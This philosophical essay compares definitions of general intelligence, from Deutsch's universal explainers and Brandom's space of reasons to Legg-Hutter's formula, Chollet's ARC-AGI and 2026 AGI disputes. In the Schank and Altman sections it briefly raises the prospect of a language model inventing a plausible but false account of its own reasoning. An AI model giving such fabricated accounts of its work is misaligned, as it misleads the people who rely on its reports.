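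Deutsch contrasts people with chess programs, which programmers have improved since 1948 by narrowing the search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A person who learns chess can also refuse to play, try for the most interesting position instead of a win, or invent another game. So he doesn't expect anyone to reach general intelligence by giving a program more and more separate skills.

Deutsch's best argument for this comes from *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. Suppose someone in 1900 had asked what knowledge the world would need to generate plenty of electricity in 2000. Nobody would have named the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built in 1900 that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, however much it knew about steam engines.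 If nobody can list in advance the ideas a problem will require, then a mind that can solve unforeseen problems must be able to consider ideas that nobody thought to list.

Earlier in the conversation, Pinker had described intelligence as a gadget, or set of gadgets, that solves some problems in some environments and not others. Bodies and technologies are full of specialised parts because specialisation is efficient, and he saw no reason why one mechanism should do everything. Deutsch pointed out that washing machines now contain universal computers, because a general-purpose chip became cheaper than custom circuits. Pinker replied that a washing machine would still be a poor choice for playing video games. Both can be right, since Pinker was talking about what is worth building and Deutsch about what a mind must be able to consider. But the uranium example doesn't show that any single mind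 needs this openness, because a community of specialists could find the answer if one of them happened to be studying uranium.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch's case that people can explain everything explicable starts from the theory of computation. It goes roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can imitate any physical process as closely as we like, given the right program and enough time and memory.
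2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. All thinking is computation.
4. So a human brain can think anything that any other mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.
5. So people can create any explanation that any mind could create.

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch defended the first claim and inferred from it that AGI must be possible. He supported the second in a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, by noting that we can work through the operations of a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) by mental arithmetic. The next two claims are in the 2019 essay.

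The last step, concluding that people are universal explainers, needs the extra premise that the program people already run can reach any explanation by guessing and criticising. The earlier steps are only about hardware, and a laptop running a chess program is also a universal computer, yet it explains nothing. Deutsch agrees, and told Sana's interviewers that a brain, a chess engine and a language model have the same computational power and differ only in their programs, and that we don't understand the program for general intelligence even in principle. A laptop could run that program but isn't running it. Likewise, a human brain might be able to run the program of a mind with ideas far beyond ours, but a person would first have to get hold of that program.

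The fourth claim also uses the word "think" without separating carrying out a computation from understanding it. Someone with enough paper and patience could follow every step of an alien's program by hand and write down the alien's theory at the end without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following English instructions for handling the symbols. Deutsch's example of mindless computation is adding 357 to 753 in one's head. But mental arithmetic is also his evidence that the brain is universal, so he has established only that we can do any amount of mindless computation.

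Creating an explanation in Deutsch's sense includes recognising that it is a good one. A very simple program could print every explanation by printing all possible texts in order of length, but it would also print every false explanation, without distinguishing them. The extra premise therefore has to cover our ability to criticise explanations as well as invent them.

Deutsch supports the premise mainly by attacking the alternative. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch answered that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, and if it is anything else, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is like believing in the supernatural. But the world might be entirely explicable while the human program, like the chess program, never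 gets to some of the explanations. Deutsch could say that we would then improve our program, but we would have to know what it lacked. In the same book he called it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he only tentatively assumed that no level of ability lies between narrow skill and full universality. The premise is therefore a conjecture that the theory of computation doesn't prove, though this wouldn't embarrass Deutsch, who thinks all knowledge is guesswork that has survived criticism.

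### Creating an explanation and conveying one

An explanation in Deutsch's sense does not have to be communicated to anyone. He says it can be "verbal or not", and one of his examples is of somebody watching another person prepare a fire by cutting a groove in some wood and gathering dry kindling to put in it. The watcher can copy this only by guessing what each action is for, and a correct guess is already an explanation, although nobody has spoken.

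Deutsch also thinks the recipient does the hard part of communication. In the Sana interview he rejected what Popper called the bucket theory of the mind, in which one person pours knowledge into another. In his view, listeners have to guess what a speaker means from the words, which is why we all end up with slightly different versions of our native language. He believes creativity evolved for receiving culture in this way. For hundreds of thousands of years people hardly used it for anything else, which would explain why their technology barely improved.

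The experiment with the weighted wheel is a difficulty for this account. Deutsch says that nobody can imitate complex new behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. The participants knew they were moving the weights to make the wheel faster, but they didn't know how the weights had that effect. So the argument from imitation may show that our ancestors could work out one another's aims, but it doesn't show that they knew why their techniques worked.

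If Deutsch is right, the words "to others" add little to the solve-and-explain definition. In his view, a mind is general because it solves problems by creating explanations, and telling somebody about them is one more problem for it to solve. This view doesn't unfairly treat people as less intelligent because they have trouble communicating what they understand, but it leaves observers without their most obvious way of checking whether someone has an explanation at all.

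### The adults who couldn't read a driving licence

If people are universal explainers, any healthy adult should be able to understand quantum computing. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Deutsch that this looks false. He said that 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

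Deutsch accepted that severe brain damage prevents some people from doing such tasks. But if a quarter of the population can't do them, he said, the cause must be software, meaning people's knowledge, habits and interests. He mentioned a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and relatives who had to migrate and soon spoke languages they had never expected to need. Someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic could come to understand quantum computing, but would first have to learn much of a new culture.

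Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might unconsciously respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share, and so treat both children alike. This is possible, but he had no idea what the trait was, so the suggestion falls short of his own standard for a good explanation.

His theory allows brains to differ in speed and memory, so he could have granted that some people are born slower learners and still maintained that nothing is permanently out of their reach. But that concession would make universality much less impressive, because a person who would need 3,000 years to learn quantum computing would count as a universal explainer just as much as one who needs a semester.

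It may be impossible to find out that a mind is *not* universal, because one can always attribute a failure to too little time, memory, background knowledge or interest. When Patel asked what could falsify the claim that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that it is a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. He argued that claims of permanent mystery are bad explanations because one could make them about anything. He said one could just as well claim that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. He does accept a limit when somebody can show why it exists, as logicians have with undecidable propositions in mathematics.

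This seems right as advice to researchers, since people who assume that a problem is beyond them won't solve it. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular being is generally intelligent. Engineers can tell that a computer chip is universal, apart from memory limits, by checking that it can perform a short list of basic operations, so they don't have to test it on every possible program. There is no such list for explaining. Deutsch told Sana that he would expect the first sign of AGI to be a published theory of what general intelligence is, rather than anything a machine did. With that theory we could perhaps check for universality, but nobody has it yet.

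### The parrot that says "red"

Sellars and Brandom ask the more basic question of what it takes to have a thought about anything. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagined a tie salesman called John whose shop has just installed electric lighting. John calls a tie green, and a neighbour takes him outside and shows him that it is blue. John gradually learns to say that a tie looks green in the shop, and to work out its real colour from that. Sellars used the story to argue that having the concept of green requires some grasp of which conditions are good for judging colours, and so a whole set of other concepts. To credit someone with knowledge, he wrote, is to place them in a "space of reasons", where they can justify what they say.

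Brandom developed this into a theory of meaning in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000). He asks us to imagine a parrot that reliably squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and a person who says the same words on the same occasions. The person knows that a red thing is coloured and not green, and that a scarlet thing is red. If the thing is a tomato, she may conclude that it is ripe. If somebody objects that the lamp is tinted, she knows that this counts against her claim and might take the tomato to a window to check. The parrot can do none of this, so it isn't claiming anything, even though we can infer from its squawk that something is red, much as we can infer from rust that iron has been wet.

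For Brandom, having a concept means mastering such connections. People who make a claim commit themselves to it and to whatever follows from it, and others can ask what entitles them to it. Everyone in a conversation keeps a rough score of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they have good reasons. Brandom calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons.

The game needs other players because without them there would be no difference between being right and seeming right. A creature alone from birth could form habits, but if it started calling blue things "red", nothing would make this a mistake rather than a new habit. Other speakers supply a standard by holding one another to what they have said. A castaway who grew up among speakers is not a counterexample, because she can keep holding herself to the standards she learned from them.

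This is a much stronger claim than the evolutionary ones. If Brandom is right, a being that could never give a reason would have no concepts, and so could not understand what problem it faced. But giving a reason isn't the same as explaining a solution. "It's scarlet, so it's red" justifies calling something red without showing why anything works. Brandom also accepts that people can know something without being able to say how they know it, as long as they can use the concepts involved. Someone who reliably recognises forged paintings but can't say what gives them away still knows what follows from a painting being a forgery. So his theory makes reasons essential to thought, but allows for many solutions that the people who reach them can't explain.

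### Do infants and animals have concepts?

The main objection to Brandom is that his theory appears to imply that babies and animals without language have no concepts. A dog that hears its owner's car and runs to the door seems to have some idea of who is coming. The theory also makes it hard to explain how children learn to speak. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1970s that children learn a word by working out which concept it expresses, which they can't do unless they already have the concept.

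Sellars's answer to the puzzle about learning was that adults, who know the rules of the language, train a child to conform to them well before the child can follow a rule or know that one exists. The child says "red" at the right times, much like the parrot, and adults correct the mistakes. The connections come gradually, and there is no particular moment when the child starts to have concepts. This is a plausible description of how children learn to talk. It is less convincing about what goes on in them beforehand, because children must already sort and remember things quite well for the training to work, and parrots given similar training don't become speakers.

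Brandom responds to the question of animals by distinguishing sentience, being awake and aware as a cat is, from sapience, which involves reasons. He doesn't deny that animals perceive, learn and respond reliably to kinds of things, but he reserves the word "concept" for something more. In later work he described several grades of conceptual ability, starting with sorting things under labels, so the boundary need not be as sharp as the parrot example suggests.

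That makes the disagreement partly verbal, but it also considerably weakens the solve-and-explain definition. If animals can sort, predict and find their way around obstacles without concepts in Brandom's sense, then much problem-solving happens without giving and asking for reasons. He has shown only that reasons are necessary for thought that can be right or wrong about its own grounds. One could argue that this kind of thought deserves the name "general intelligence", since only a being that has it can ask whether its method will work on a new kind of problem. That argument would support the highest-grade reading, which ranks explainers above other solvers.

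### Negarestani's artificial speaker

The philosopher Reza Negarestani applied these ideas to artificial minds in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). "Spirit" is Hegel's *Geist*, mind understood as something that exists in a community and its history. Negarestani agrees with many AI researchers that a mind is defined by what it does, so biology is not essential, but he disagrees with them about what a mind does. In a long thought experiment, he builds an imaginary artificial agent in stages, starting with abilities like perceiving and tracking the order of events. The agent becomes a thinker in the full sense only by interacting with other agents in a language, where it can make claims, answer challenges to them and change its mind.

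Negarestani thinks this practice also makes intelligence open-ended. An agent that can ask for reasons can ask for reasons for its own goals, and eventually for its idea of what intelligence is. A system that pursues a fixed goal with ever more computing power can't do that, however well it performs. Deutsch reaches a similar position from a very different direction. He thinks an AGI must be able to revise its objectives, and he compares creating one to raising a child.

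One objection is that Negarestani describes how humans became thinkers and turns it into a requirement for every mind. If a mind is what it does, a machine that did all the same things should count, even if nobody had raised it. He can reply that taking part in a practice is itself something a mind does, so others must be able to challenge the machine and hold it to its answers now, whatever its history. This reply works, but it weakens the claim about community, because the machine then needs someone to answer to but needn't have grown up among speakers. The thought experiment also doesn't describe a machine anyone has built, so it can suggest what a general mind would need but can't show that a different design would fail.

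### Schank's explanation test

Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, wanted a test that programmers could use. In *Explanation Patterns* (1986), he proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with a test of explanation, because fooling a judge is weak evidence that a program understands anything. He placed understanding on a scale. At the low end, a program makes sense of an event and can say what happened. Further up, at what he called cognitive understanding, it can say why it reached its conclusions, which hypotheses it rejected and how its earlier experiences led it to them. The far end is complete empathy, as between very old friends, which he didn't expect of computers.

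Schank also had a theory of where explanations come from, a question Popper and Deutsch leave mostly open. He thought people rarely invent an explanation from nothing, and instead recall one for some earlier surprise and adjust it. His group's program SWALE tried to explain the death of Swale, a champion racehorse that died suddenly in 1984, a few days after winning a major race. The program retrieved the case of the runner Jim Fixx, who had died while jogging, and adapted its explanation to propose that the horse might also have had a hidden heart defect and died from the strain of running. It also used the singer Janis Joplin's overdose to propose that drugs were involved.

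Cognitive understanding in Schank's sense requires a program to explain its own reasoning faithfully. A program that offers a good theory of why racehorses die must also report the hypotheses it really rejected. This makes the test much harder to fake than Turing's, provided that someone can check the report. In the 1980s researchers could, because they had written the program's rules and could read a record of its steps. The main objection is that a system whose workings nobody can read might invent a plausible history of its reasoning, and the examiner could then judge only how convincing it sounds. The test is also hard for people, who often can't say where an idea came from.

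### Altman's question about quantum gravity

SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch discussed these matters with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it…* quotes a test Altman proposed, in which a future model, GPT-8, works out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century. The model can also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on that one. Altman asked whether Deutsch would then accept it as an AGI, and Deutsch said, "I think it would, yes."

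The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view more fully. Deutsch said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations rather than mechanically turning them into actions. The Decoder presents this as his response to the test. But Altman may have built the test around Deutsch's remark, since he opens his question by referring to something Deutsch had just said about Einstein and then asks for the model's "story".

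Deutsch's agreement to any test seems odd, because in 2019 he had written that an AGI has no fixed, testable criterion of success and that testing a program while developing it could do harm. But he also wrote in the same piece that we would probably know an AGI when we saw one. The two statements are compatible if recognising a finished mind is easier than specifying one in advance.

Altman's test is close to the solve-and-explain definition, but with one very hard problem in place of arbitrary ones. Windows Central objected that a system could solve quantum gravity and be no good at much else. Deutsch's uranium argument suggests a reply. A problem that has resisted everyone probably needs ideas from some unexpected field, so solving it would be good evidence of breadth, but not proof.

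The story is the harder part to assess. A physicist can check an explanation of quantum gravity regardless of how the model arrived at it. But an account of why the model chose the problem is useful only if it is true, and a language model can write a convincing false one. If a user had typed "solve quantum gravity", the true account would simply be that the model worked on the problem because it was asked to. So Altman's test, like Schank's, requires a faithful explanation, and a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model has given one.

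Even the solving half would be hard to judge. In November 2026 a Stanford physicist published a paper that claimed a quantum theory of gravity and credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgements. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) judged that the paper didn't come close to establishing one. He had AI agents list the known obstacles to the paper's general approach and check how the paper dealt with each. Of 21 obstacles, it solved one, sidestepped seven, used assumptions to get past six and didn't mention the other seven. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, as Oppenheim noted, but nothing comparable exists for physics. To decide whether GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity, physicists would have to follow its explanation and look for errors.

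## The case for defining intelligence by performance alone

Defenders of performance definitions can say that anyone who requires explanations confuses intelligence with our way of finding out about it. A driving examiner has to sit in the car to find out whether someone can drive, but people can drive without an examiner. Similarly, physicists would need GPT-8's explanation to check its theory of quantum gravity, but that doesn't make explaining part of being intelligent.

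### Explaining as one more task

On this view, explaining is one task among many, so a tutor who was very bad at it but good at almost everything else would still be generally intelligent.

A separate requirement to explain solutions could also build a human habit into the concept of intelligence. People live in groups and spend much of their lives teaching and persuading one another, so we expect a clever being to give reasons. Octopuses mostly live alone. If one could solve problems of every kind, it would be odd to deny it general intelligence because its species never had any use for explanations.

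Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, kept language out of their definition for a similar reason. An agent needs a way to learn its goal. We can tell people their goal, but we can't tell a dog or a cat, so a definition that relied on spoken instructions would exclude animals. Legg and Hutter used rewards instead, as animal trainers do.

Requiring explanations is attractive because it helps rule out people who solve problems by luck, but performance definitions can deal with luck too. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots him. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that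 a measure should reward agents, on average, for doing what was most likely to work. Luck evens out over enough different problems, so solvers don't need to explain their solutions.

The argument that a broad measure of performance already includes understanding works less well for explaining, because much of the benefit of an explanation goes to the recipient. A child who already knows how to solve an arithmetic problem gains little by explaining it to a classmate, who may gain a lot. A measure of the child's own success leaves out the classmate's gain unless it includes a task that rewards her for what the classmate learns. Anyone can add such a task, but they then have to decide how much it should count.

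### The formula, with two boxes and two agents

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to people, flies and chatbots alike. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

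- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is an environment, a similar rule for observations and rewards;
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1;
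- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't give them all the same weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which favours agents that try simple hypotheses first. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests also favour simple hypotheses. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, we say 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58.

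Suppose there are only two environments, each a box with an up button and a down button. An agent gets ten presses and earns 0.1 for each correct one. In the steady box, up is always correct. In the switching box, either button is correct on the first press, and after that the correct button is the one the agent didn't press last time. If the steady box has a complexity of 3 bits and the switching box 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. These complexities are invented, and the real ones would depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs.

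The first agent, Alternator, presses up, down, up, down whatever happens. It gets all ten presses right in the switching box and five in the steady box. The second agent, Learner, presses up twice. If the second press earns a reward, it keeps pressing up. Otherwise, it alternates, starting with up. It makes no mistakes in the steady box and one in the switching box.

| | Reward in steady box (weight 1/8) | Reward in switching box (weight 1/32) | Weighted total |
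|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.094 |
| Learner | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.125 + 0.028125 ≈ 0.153 |

Alternator does better in the more complex box, but Learner has the higher total because it adapts. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score. It excels in one complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and is useless in simple ones. They rank it below a very basic program that records its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats whatever brought the most reward.

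This formula covers explaining but gives it almost no weight. The set $E$ includes environments in which a listener rewards the agent for a good explanation, but a program that simulates a listener who can follow an argument would presumably be very long. If it took a million bits, the weight would be $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and an agent could fail completely at explaining with no noticeable effect on its score. The same is true of medicine, cooking and most other things people value, so the formula isn't biased against explaining in particular.

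Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this, and they think a definition should come before a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes some fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. Defining intelligence by a fixed list of tests would have the same weakness.

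### What Chollet's definition corrects

AI developers had been exploiting this weakness for years, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wrote that they can "buy" skill at any known task. One way is to build in the solution. A programmer can write a chatbot's reply to every expected question, and the only intelligence involved is the programmer's. The other way is to add training data. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

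Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. This efficiency depends on the range of tasks, the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and the generalization difficulty (how different the tasks are from those it has already met). Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it masters harder and less familiar tasks with less prior knowledge and less practice. Suppose two people speak equally good Portuguese after a year of the same lessons, but only one of them grew up speaking Spanish. The other has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense, because she reached the same level with less relevant knowledge at the start.

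Chollet's definition is still a performance definition, since it measures success at tasks and doesn't require explanations. But a test's inputs and outputs aren't enough to measure intelligence, because two systems that give identical answers can differ greatly in intelligence if one had seen a million similar questions and the other ten. Requiring explanations was appealing partly because it might exclude rigid solvers, which can do only what somebody prepared them for, but Chollet's definition excludes them without that requirement.

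Chollet's argument also weakens the complaint about human habits. He rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all minds on one absolute scale. He argued that any measure has to specify a range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. One of his reasons was the no-free-lunch theorem, that no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. But if we start from human tasks, we need a reason to leave out explaining, which is one of the most common.

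Chollet had a reason to leave explanation out of a test. He wanted to compare people and machines fairly, without either benefiting from knowledge picked up beforehand. So he ruled out tasks that rely on language or learned symbols such as arrows, and allowed only basic assumptions that humans are probably born with, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. This is a good reason for a fair test to avoid explanations, but it doesn't show that a being unable to explain anything would be just as intelligent.

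### Ten abilities at 10% each

Applying a performance definition to real systems requires a benchmark or something like it. Chollet noted that benchmarks are cheap to run and treat every system the same way, while human judges are expensive and subjective. A computer can check a number, but judging an explanation takes someone who understands it. That is probably a large part of why so few benchmarks score explanations, and it has little to do with what intelligence is.

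Without an agreed measure, disputes about AGI tend to remain unresolved. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes one about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Marcus had himself helped to write *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of mental test data. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them,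 vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. These scores are out of date, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues listed no newer ones.

Communication counts for quite a lot in this scheme. Writing is worth 3%, and a system can earn all of it by scoring 4 out of 6 on the essay questions of an American graduate admissions test. Voice quality, which includes holding a conversation without long delays, is worth another 3%. Theory of mind is worth 2%, and includes realising that a shopper who picks up a closed can of Pringles doesn't know that the contents are mouldy. Explainers need this ability to work out what the listener doesn't know. One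 of the sample history questions also asks for an explanation of the causes of the Thirty Years' War. But the list of abilities doesn't include explaining how one solved a problem or helping a listener to solve further problems.

We could add explaining as an eleventh ability with the same weight as the rest. A system that failed at it completely would lose about 9 points out of 100, but it wouldn't be generally intelligent under the solve-and-explain definition. So the two kinds of definition can include the same abilities and still differ on whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

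Hendrycks and colleagues see a problem with adding up scores, too. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also argues that averages hide such weaknesses, and it proposes combining the scores in a way that exposes them. One simple way to do this is to take the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which would give GPT-5 a score of zero. People who accept this treatment of memory can't object to the solve-and-explain definition merely because it lets one failure outweigh many successes. They would have to argue that a mind needs memory more than it needs the ability to explain, which seems plausible for an octopus but much less so for a teacher or a doctor.

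Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a different scheme, from Google DeepMind, that compares AI with people skilled at each task. A "competent" AGI beats half of them, an "expert" AGI beats 90%, and a superintelligent AI beats them all. The tasks include metacognitive ones, such as planning and self-evaluation, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. These come as close to faithful explanation as anything in these schemes, because a system that can identify which of its answers are unreliable has some information about how it reached them. But the scheme doesn't require the system to explain to anyone why its correct answers are right.

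### ARC-AGI and the notes a model keeps

Chollet turned his definition into a series of tests, ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, regards efficiency as part of intelligence, so its *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost. Cost is only a loose substitute for what Chollet defined, since a system can be cheap to run after an enormous amount of training.

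Scores have risen very quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results that the foundation released on 4 December for its competitions. OpenAI's models were not competition entries, and their results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score with the foundation's standard harness, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) compares it with the score from OpenAI's own harness.

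| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 2025 (history) | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | December 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Competition winner | December 2026 | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness | November 2026 | 70.3% |
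| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | November 2026 | 100% |

A model can get a perfect score on a benchmark and still do some things badly. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that users complained about its failures.

ARC-AGI doesn't score communication, so a player who explained a game's rules well but lost would get no credit for the explanation. But differences in results between harnesses suggest that something like explaining may affect scores indirectly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense a long history instead of losing it. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which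 no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

With the standard harness, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward notes that it chose to keep. Writing useful notes is a bit like explaining the game to the next player, so a model that explained things better to its later self might score higher. This is speculation, as the harnesses may differ in other ways. If it is right, it supports the performance view, because explaining well would raise the score by helping the model solve problems, and the definition would not need to require explanation separately.

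The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models that took different tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met but have opponents in common. The index doesn't specify a score at which a model becomes an AGI. Communication counts only as far as the underlying benchmarks score it, and most of them check final answers in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. A model therefore gains little, if anything, from being able to explain its answers.

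### The *Nature* commentary

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, four researchers at the University of California San Diego answer yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They think we already have enough evidence to settle the matter without a single decisive test. As quoted by Daily Nous, they start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then argue that we infer other people's intelligence "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads, and that we should apply the same standard to machines.

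Johnson, writing for the university, describes three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. The researchers judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third. They also distinguished the requirements of intelligence from other human traits. They don't think intelligence requires the ability to move, for example, because Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

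The case for defining intelligence by performance alone has become stronger since February. By July, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. This was a new problem in the relevant sense, so the proof counts against some critics' argument that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems.

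When intelligence is defined by performance alone, conversation is part of the evidence, and anyone who talks to a system for long will ask it why something is true. But explanations count no more than other kinds of performance, so a system that explained badly could make up for it by doing other things well.

In a comment on the Daily Nous post, Daniel Story objects that the researchers define general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuse critics of bias towards humans for saying that it requires a body. Story has a point, and using humans as the standard also matters for explaining. Humans explain things constantly, in teaching, medicine, law and science. A system that couldn't do this would fail at so many human tasks that it could hardly do "almost all" of them. On this definition, then, a generally intelligent system probably has to be able to explain things, even though explaining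 isn't listed as a separate condition.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the same thing. The difference can matter because AGI is also a commercial milestone that contracts are tied to. Evidence that a system has a general ability may not show that it has reached that milestone.

### Maudlin's look-up table

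The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, rejected the commentary's starting point. He argued that a machine could in principle handle any task involving typed questions and answers by finding each question in a large enough look-up table and printing the answer next to it. He said that nobody would call the machine itself intelligent, only its programmers. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981.

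Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table would be intelligent by their definition if it succeeded across a huge range of environments, regardless of how it did so. This is consistent, but it gives up much of what people ordinarily mean by "intelligent". Most people would think it important to know that a brilliant conversationalist was reading from a list.

A common reply is that no such table could exist. The information theorist Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, since context makes most letters easy to guess. At that rate, there are about $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, sensible conversations of 1,000 letters, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real system that copes with whatever people type must therefore do something cleverer than look up whole conversations.

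Maudlin thinks this reply misses the point, because he was arguing about what intelligence is, and an impossible machine can refute a definition as well as a real one can. He is right about that. If the table isn't intelligent, then intelligence must be more than success at tasks, however large the table would have to be. But the commentary also claims that good performance is good evidence that a real system is intelligent. An impossible machine weakens that claim much less, just as the possibility of a perfect hologram is no reason to doubt that there is a chair in the room.

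Maudlin has a separate argument about evidence. In a grocery store we can tell at a glance that fruit was grown, but a glance would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had been working hard on imitation fruit. Likewise, he says, it isn't bias to take into account that engineers built a language model and that it never grew up or went to school. This is a good reason to be suspicious of fluent conversation, which a system can pick up by imitating people. It is a weaker reason to be suspicious of a proof, because a correct proof of an open conjecture does everything we wanted a human proof to do, whereas an imitation apple can't be eaten.

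He adds that language models show that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes the models are unintelligent, which the commentary denies.

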